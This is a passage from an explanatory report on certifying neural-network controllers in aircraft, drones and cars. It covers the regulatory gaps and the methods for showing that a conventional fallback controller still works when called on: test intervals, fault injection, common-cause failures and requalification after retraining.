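The paper also describes a much stricter limit on removal. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will at first accept learned components only below levels A and B, because it has little service experience with them and no agreed way to meet some objectives at the highest levels. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that being one part of a larger system does not by itself lower a network's level. So, whatever its record, a network whose failure could by itself bring down an airliner currently has no accepted route to approval in Europe.

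The planned industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, has the same gap, because it will at first cover only levels C and D. It comes from a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE that has worked on machine learning in aviation since 2019. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, due on 31 December. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a more basic objection, that the draft concentrates too much on how developers build a network. The agency wants applicants to measure the finished network, including its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in input.

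Guidance is further behind for reinforcement learning, which produced the drone network and most of the controllers in the dependence experiments. EASA's 2024 paper left it for later. In June, EASA (2026) proposed a third issue that adds reinforcement learning and also covers systems working without a person present, and it took comments until August. EUROCAE plans to publish its own study of how reinforcement learning fits ED-324 in June 2027.

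Binding European rules will take longer. EASA published a first proposal in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as a generic framework, with a second proposal to apply it to each area of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the agency was moving towards the requirements for specific areas.

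Regulators have approved learned software where little depends on it. Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, replaced a slow calculation of the best cruising altitude with a compact neural network, and the FAA agreed on a way to certify it at level D. The network only advises a pilot, who can ignore it. The FAA also regards drones and cargo flights as ways to gain experience with learned software, so a small delivery drone may face a less demanding process than an airliner.

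ASTM F3269 is the standard that best fits a learned primary controller. It allows less evidence for a complex primary controller if engineers have checked the monitor and the recovery function as thoroughly as the severity of the hazard requires. An operator who removes the recovery function therefore also removes the justification for accepting less evidence about the primary controller.

The international documents on AI and functional safety are less specific. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes measures such as redundancy and a supervisor that can constrain an AI component or switch to a conventional one. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, but the TS 22440 series is meant to turn its guidance into requirements. Under ISO/PAS 8800, manufacturers build a safety argument for the AI in a road vehicle and choose the architecture that supports it.

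The UN rules on automated driving, adopted on 24 June 2026, require the car to handle failures. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that officials expect the rules to take effect in January 2027. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that if a feature relies on a person to take over and nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe, controlled state. A learned controller could in principle perform that manoeuvre. Manufacturers must describe how the system responds to failures, and GlobalAutoRegs lists fallback operation, redundancy and diverse systems among the possible responses.

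The rules rely heavily on a safety case, which is a documented argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers must also monitor and report the car's performance on the road. A company such as NVIDIA could therefore propose to drop its classical driving stack, but it would have to replace every part of the safety case that depends on that stack.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Under the article, redundancy "may include backup or fail-safe plans", which leaves the choice to the provider. For systems that keep learning in service, providers must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation. The Act applies to aircraft and cars mainly through their own safety laws, so its practical effect on a learned flight controller will depend on the rules EASA is still writing.

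## How to show that the fallback works when called on

An operator who accepts limited evidence about a network because a fallback can take over needs to know that the fallback still works years after engineers checked it. An operator who is considering removing the fallback needs to know this too, because if the fallback was never needed, an accident-free record doesn't show whether it was working or had been broken for months.

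Engineers call a backup *operable* when it can do its job on demand. Under US reactor licences, equipment is operable only if it can perform its safety function and everything it depends on, such as power, cooling and instruments, can support that function. By that definition, a drone's hover-and-land routine stops being operable once the battery has too little charge for the descent, even if the code is correct.

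### How an idle backup decays

When a controller is in daily use, most of its faults show up because the drone flies badly. An idle fallback can have a dormant fault, which stays hidden until somebody tests the fallback or needs it. For example, if a connector to the fallback's processor corrodes, the drone flies exactly as before, because the network's commands take another route.

Maintenance can also lapse, or can itself introduce a fault. The FAA (2020) describes an example in its review of the Boeing 737 MAX. The Lion Air aircraft that crashed in October 2018 had a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated, and nobody had noticed. Boeing's installation test would have exposed the error, but investigators could not establish that mechanics had performed it properly. Boeing also meant every 737 MAX to have a warning for when its two sensors of this type disagreed, but the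 warning worked only on aircraft whose airline had chosen an optional indicator.

The third kind of decay comes from changes elsewhere in the machine, which can break the fallback even though nobody has touched it. A new parcel clamp may block the height sensor that only the fallback uses, or a software update may start sending height in feet to a fallback routine that expects metres.

### How often to test

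Suppose dormant faults appear at a constant rate of λ per hour, and a test every τ hours finds and repairs them. The chance of a fault during one interval is about λτ. A fault is equally likely to appear early or late, so it stays hidden for τ/2 hours on average. The expected dead time per interval is therefore λτ × τ/2, and dividing by τ gives the average unavailability:

λτ/2.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give two readings of this average. It is the chance that a safety function cannot respond when needed, and it is also the fraction of each interval for which the function is down. With one fault in 100,000 hours (λ = 10⁻⁵), it works out as follows:

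| Time between tests | Average unavailability | Unavailability just before a test |
|---|---|---|
| A year | 4.4% | 8.4% |
| A month | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| A week | 0.08% | 0.17% |
| A day | 0.01% | 0.02% |

The drone calculation is based on the assumption that the fallback fails on one true demand in a hundred. At this fault rate, dormant faults alone would cause that many failures unless somebody tests the fallback at least every 2,000 hours (about 12 weeks).

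Testing more often helps only up to a point. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare add terms for defects that the test does not exercise and for time lost to testing and repair. If one fallback in a hundred has a defect that the test can't find, no schedule will bring the unavailability below 1 per cent. And if each test disables the fallback for two hours while the machine keeps running, daily testing makes the fallback unavailable about 8 per cent of the time. The best interval in that case is √(2 × 2/10⁻⁵), or about 632 hours, close to monthly. A drone's operator can avoid this problem by testing the fallback on the ground.

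The fault rate is uncertain, and a small operator may never learn it. The owner of one drone would wait about 11 years, on average, for the first dormant fault, while an operator testing a fleet of 1,000 drones monthly would find about seven a month.

### Hidden failures in airliners

Airbus deals with dormant faults mainly by keeping its backup computers active. Traverse and colleagues explain that a standby computer stays powered so that faults show up and the computer can isolate them. Each computer also always controls some part of the aircraft while it stands by for the rest. Airbus prefers this continuous monitoring to scheduled tests because fewer failures remain hidden when an aircraft departs. The drawback is that immature monitoring can burden airlines with too many alarms.

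Airbus's engineers worked to a flight-control rule under which one failure combined with one hidden failure must not cause a catastrophe, unless very strict maintenance covers the hidden one. The general US rules were weaker. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) acknowledges that they did not prevent the approval of an aircraft in which a hidden failure and one other could cause a catastrophic accident. Under the new rule, designers must eliminate such hidden failures where practical. If two failures could together destroy the aircraft, and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the applicant has to show that:

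- adding more fault tolerance is impractical;
- once the hidden failure is present, a catastrophe from any further failure is still "remote";
- the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with any one further failure add up to no more than 1 in 1,000.

The FAA's accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, turns the last figure into a test interval. The failure rate multiplied by the time the failure can stay hidden should not exceed 1/1,000, so a part that fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour needs a check every 100 hours. If the second failure happens once in a million hours, the combination meets the airliner target of 10⁻⁹. If it happens once in 100,000 hours, the part needs a check every 10 hours to meet that target. The guidance also tells designers not to rely on periodic checks where reliable monitoring is practical.

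Small drones don't have to meet this rule, but the same arithmetic applies to them. A dormant fault in the fallback is a hidden first failure, and a real event that requires the fallback is the second.

### What a takeover consists of

A self-check can show that the fallback's processor is running, but a takeover needs much more than that. Four things have to go right in order:

1. The monitor detects the danger in time.
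2. The switch connects the fallback to the motors and disconnects the primary.
3. The machine is still in a state from which the fallback can recover it.
4. The fallback brings the machine to a safe end.

If each part works 99 times in 100, and they fail independently, the whole takeover fails about 4 times in 100.

All four worked for an F-16 student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. Hobbs and colleagues recount that he passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, which the Air Force had fitted less than two years earlier, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

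The third part is easy to underestimate because the state at handover includes the fallback's memory as well as the machine's position and speed. Many hand-written controllers keep a running total of past errors to cancel steady disturbances such as wind. Suppose a drone's fallback reduces thrust by 1 per cent for every second that the drone is a metre too high. If the network flies for 30 seconds at two metres above the height stored in the idle fallback, the total grows to 60 per cent. When the fallback takes over, it cuts the thrust by that amount and the drone drops. A tester who always switched over within a second of take-off would never see this problem. Engineers can prevent it by resetting the total at handover.

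The fourth part needs a proper definition of "end". A drone test has to continue until the drone is on the ground with its motors off. A drone in a stable hover is not yet safe, because its battery will run out.

### Counting successful takeovers

The F-16 recovery is a good demonstration, but one success provides almost no evidence about the failure rate. By the same reasoning as for accident-free hours, an operator needs 299 successes in a row to claim with 95 per cent confidence that *q* is below 1 per cent, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to 473. To claim with the same confidence that *q* is below one in 1,000, the operator needs 2,995 trials without a failure.

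Each trial has to resemble a true demand, and true demands are rare. At one per 100,000 hours, the drone fleet would need to fly about 30 million hours to encounter 299 of them. Needless takeovers happen a hundred times as often, so 1,000 drones flying eight hours a day would have 299 in a little over five weeks. These takeovers provide useful evidence about the switch and the landing, but they start from mild situations and can't show that the monitor would notice a real danger. To test that, the operator has to create dangerous situations.

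### Creating the demand

*Fault injection* means causing a fault on purpose and watching what happens. A tester might freeze the drone network's output at its last command, delay it by half a second, or replace it with a command for full thrust from one motor. In simulation, the tester can do this thousands of times with different winds, heights and parcels. A smaller number of runs on real hardware then check the simulation's assumptions, such as whether the switch disconnects the network.

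Airbus works in similar stages. Traverse and colleagues describe a simulation of the whole flight-control system that lets engineers inject values they could not reach in a real computer. Engineers record the test scenarios and can rerun them on each new version of the specification, then compare the results with the old version's to catch mistakes in the changes. Later tests use an "iron bird", a bench with all the system's equipment installed and powered as on the aircraft.

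In service, the operator can also schedule handovers to the fallback. If the fallback landed each drone at the depot once a day, the test interval would fall from a month to a day, and dormant faults that affect the landing would leave the fallback unavailable only about 0.01 per cent of the time. Staff would also notice if the landings became rough. NASA's F-8 team did much the same when it flew six test flights on the backup computer. Every planned handover carries some risk, so handovers are best done over a clear landing pad, and dangerous starting states still have to be tested in the simulator and on the test range.

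Between handovers, continuous self-checks can detect a failed processor or a stuck sensor within seconds. They can also compare the fallback's estimate of height with the network's. But they can't show that the motors would respond to the fallback's commands, because it isn't sending any.

### Faults that defeat both controllers

A scheduled test measures how often the fallback fails at times the tester chooses. The accident calculation uses *q*, the probability that the fallback fails *given that the primary has already failed*, which may be far higher.

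NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the chance that A and B both fail as P(A) × P(B given A), which equals P(A) × P(B) only if the failures are independent. The handbook also calls calculated probabilities of 10⁻⁹ or lower "fictitious", because they generally mean that the analysts have missed a more likely way for the failure to happen.

A fault in a shared sensor can make both controllers fail at once. Suppose the drone's fallback fails in 1 per cent of tests with healthy sensors, but one in twenty of the times it is really called on, the cause is a frozen height sensor that both controllers use. The fallback fails in all of those cases and in 1 per cent of the rest, so *q*, the probability that it fails when called on, is about 6 per cent. Tests with healthy sensors would still show a failure rate of about 1 per cent, however many were run.

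Both controllers can also fail for unrelated reasons in the same bad conditions. Suppose strong wind makes up 1 per cent of flying time but 60 per cent of true demands, and the fallback fails 20 per cent of the time in strong wind and 0.5 per cent otherwise. Tests on randomly chosen days would give a failure rate of 0.7 per cent, while the rate on true demands would be 12 per cent.

#### Programs written independently

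Writing the two controllers separately is a common defence, and Knight and Leveson tested how well it works in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more inputs and compared its answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

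Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced only about 127 inputs on which two or more programs failed.

We can calculate a conditional *q* from the published counts. Version 8 failed on 323 of the million inputs, and version 20, written at a different university, failed on all of those too. Version 20 would therefore have been worthless as a backup for version 8, even though it failed on only 936 inputs overall, less than 0.1 per cent. This is about the worst pair in the data. Version 22 failed on 1.0 per cent of all inputs and on 1.3 per cent of those on which version 6 failed, so their failures were close to independent.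 Nobody could have worked out which pairing was good from each program's own failure rate alone.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong after rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero.

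Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one small program and said that multiple versions might still be worth having. Supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification but had AI coding agents write the programs, in three programming languages. They too found more shared failures than expected, with two or more of the 48 programs failing together on 429 inputs rather than about 115. Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of all possible trios never failed.

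Unlike these programs, a simple fallback solves an easier problem than the learned controller does, so it can avoid the parts that everyone gets wrong. But the two controllers usually share the battery, the motors and some sensors. The operator should therefore list everything they share, inject a fault into each item, and count the fallback's failures only in runs where the learned controller would have crashed.

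That choice of runs affects the measured failure rate. In the earlier test for dependence, the fallback acted in 300 simulated deliveries. Sixty of these crashed with the fallback off, and five crashed with it on. If those five were among the 60, *q* is 8.3 per cent, whereas dividing by all 300 gives 1.7 per cent.

### The 737 MAX's trim wheel

A primary controller can also put the machine in a state where the backup doesn't work. This happened on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a 737 MAX that crashed shortly after take-off on 10 March 2019.

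The aircraft had an automatic function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down by tilting the adjustable tailplane. It relied on one sensor for the angle of the airflow. When that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could keep tilting the tailplane, pausing when the pilots used their electric trim switches and starting again five seconds after they let go. According to the FAA, repeated commands could tilt the tailplane so far that pilots could not counter the effect with the elevators alone.

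The backup was a hand-operated wheel in the cockpit. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reports that after two MCAS activations, the crew used the cutout switches, which stopped MCAS but left only the wheel to move the tailplane. The first officer tried it and said, "It is not working." FlightGlobal reports that the aircraft was then flying at 340 knots with the tailplane 2.5 units out of trim.

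Ethiopia's investigators later measured the force needed to turn the wheel, on a ground rig built to test the flight controls. Magnis (2020), in *Ethiopian interim report on Max 737*, a post on a pilots' forum, transcribes the results from the official report:

| Condition | Force on the wheel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On the ground | 9 lb | Easy to turn |
| 250 knots, in trim | 15 lb | Possible with one hand |
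| 340 knots, in trim | 21 lb | Jerky and tiring |
| 340 knots, 1.5 units out of trim | 30 to 40 lb | Impossible with one hand, awkward with two |
| 340 knots, 2.5 units out of trim (the accident) | Beyond the rig's range | Not tested |

One unit of trim takes 15 turns of the wheel, so correcting the whole error would have taken more than 37 turns, and one person could not move the wheel. A mechanic testing the same wheel on the ground would have found nothing wrong with it. On the A320 at Tallinn, however, trimming the tailplane by hand helped save the aircraft. Whether a crew can use a trim wheel depends on the aircraft's speed and trim at the time.

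The seven corrective actions in the FAA's summary address earlier steps in the sequence of events, and none makes the wheel easier to turn. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts only once for each event, and stops while the elevators still have enough movement left to control the aircraft. The FAA also required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

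### Requalifying the fallback after retraining

MCAS was ordinary engineered software, so its designers could at least have listed the tailplane positions it might command. Making such a list is harder for a learned primary controller, because each round of training can change the states it puts the machine in.

The fallback's safety proof still holds after the learned controller is retrained if the proof covers every state the machine can reach and its model of the machine is accurate in all of them. But the safety case for most real fallbacks depends partly on tests, and those tests started from states the machine reached under the old network.

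Suppose the drone's old network never descended faster than 5 metres per second. The fallback passed all its tests, and its proof assumes that it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The network is then retrained, with no change to the fallback's code, and learns to save time by descending at 9 metres per second. At a height of 10 metres the monitor allows this, since the speed limit there is 10 metres per second. But a quadcopter that descends quickly sinks into the air its own rotors have pushed down, and loses thrust. If the fallback can then brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 13.5 metres to stop, and the drone hits the ground at about 4.6 metres per second.

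After each retraining, the operator could start requalification by using flight logs and simulations to compare the speeds, tilts and heights the new network reaches with those from which the fallback has passed tests. The operator then reruns the recorded fault injections and adds handovers at random moments and at the most extreme moments of each flight. If the new network goes beyond the tested range, the operator can test the fallback there or set the monitor to trigger sooner, which will probably cause more needless takeovers. Earlier successes still count for handovers that both versions produce, but handovers that only the new network produces need their own 299 trials.

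Designers can also make the fallback less sensitive to the state it starts from. If an Airbus is far outside its certified range of flight, the computers switch from their elaborate control laws to a simple one that uses only the positions of the sticks and the control surfaces. The US rule for large airliners requires that, with the aircraft in any attitude, the flight controls respond appropriately and do not hinder recovery. A drone's fallback that had passed tests starting upside down would need less requalification than one tested only from level flight.

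### Operating for a time without a backup

Eventually the fallback will fail a test, and the operator will have to decide whether the machine may keep running until the fallback is repaired. Aviation and nuclear power both allow this within limits.

An airline's *minimum equipment list* sets out what may be broken when an aircraft departs, under what restrictions and often for how long. In the United States, the usual repair deadlines are 3, 10 or 120 days. The A340-600 has four computers that can control its pitch. One is enough to fly the aircraft, and Traverse and colleagues say that three would meet the safety objectives. Airbus added the fourth as a spare, so that an airline could take off with one computer failed and still have backups. Under the FAA's 2024 rule on failures that affect structural strength, the aircraft must likewise still meet the requirements after any further failure.

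A nuclear reactor's operating licence includes *technical specifications*, which set out the equipment that must be operable, the surveillance tests that show it is, and how long the plant may run without it. Equipment that fails its test counts as inoperable from then on, even if it seems to run. For example, operators start each emergency diesel generator, which supplies power if the grid fails, about once a month. If one of two generators is inoperable, they commonly have 72 hours to repair it, though some plants have justified longer limits with a risk analysis. Within about a day, they must also either establish that the other generator doesn't have the same fault or test it. If they miss the deadline, they must shut the reactor down in stages over the following hours.

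A time limit on each outage works because risk accumulates with exposure, but repeated outages can make the limit ineffective. The example drone has about 2 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour with its fallback and 10⁻⁵ without it. If its operator used a three-day allowance every month, the drone would fly without a fallback for a tenth of its hours, and its average accident rate would be about six times normal. The operator would need to cap the total time without a fallback as well as the length of each outage.

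The drone also has no fourth computer, and its only fallback has failed. The closest equivalent to an aircraft's list would therefore ground it until the fallback is repaired, or restrict it to flying over empty fields. If the fault appears in mid-flight, flying for ten more minutes adds less than two chances in a million of an accident, so continuing to a proper landing site is probably safer than landing at once in a street.
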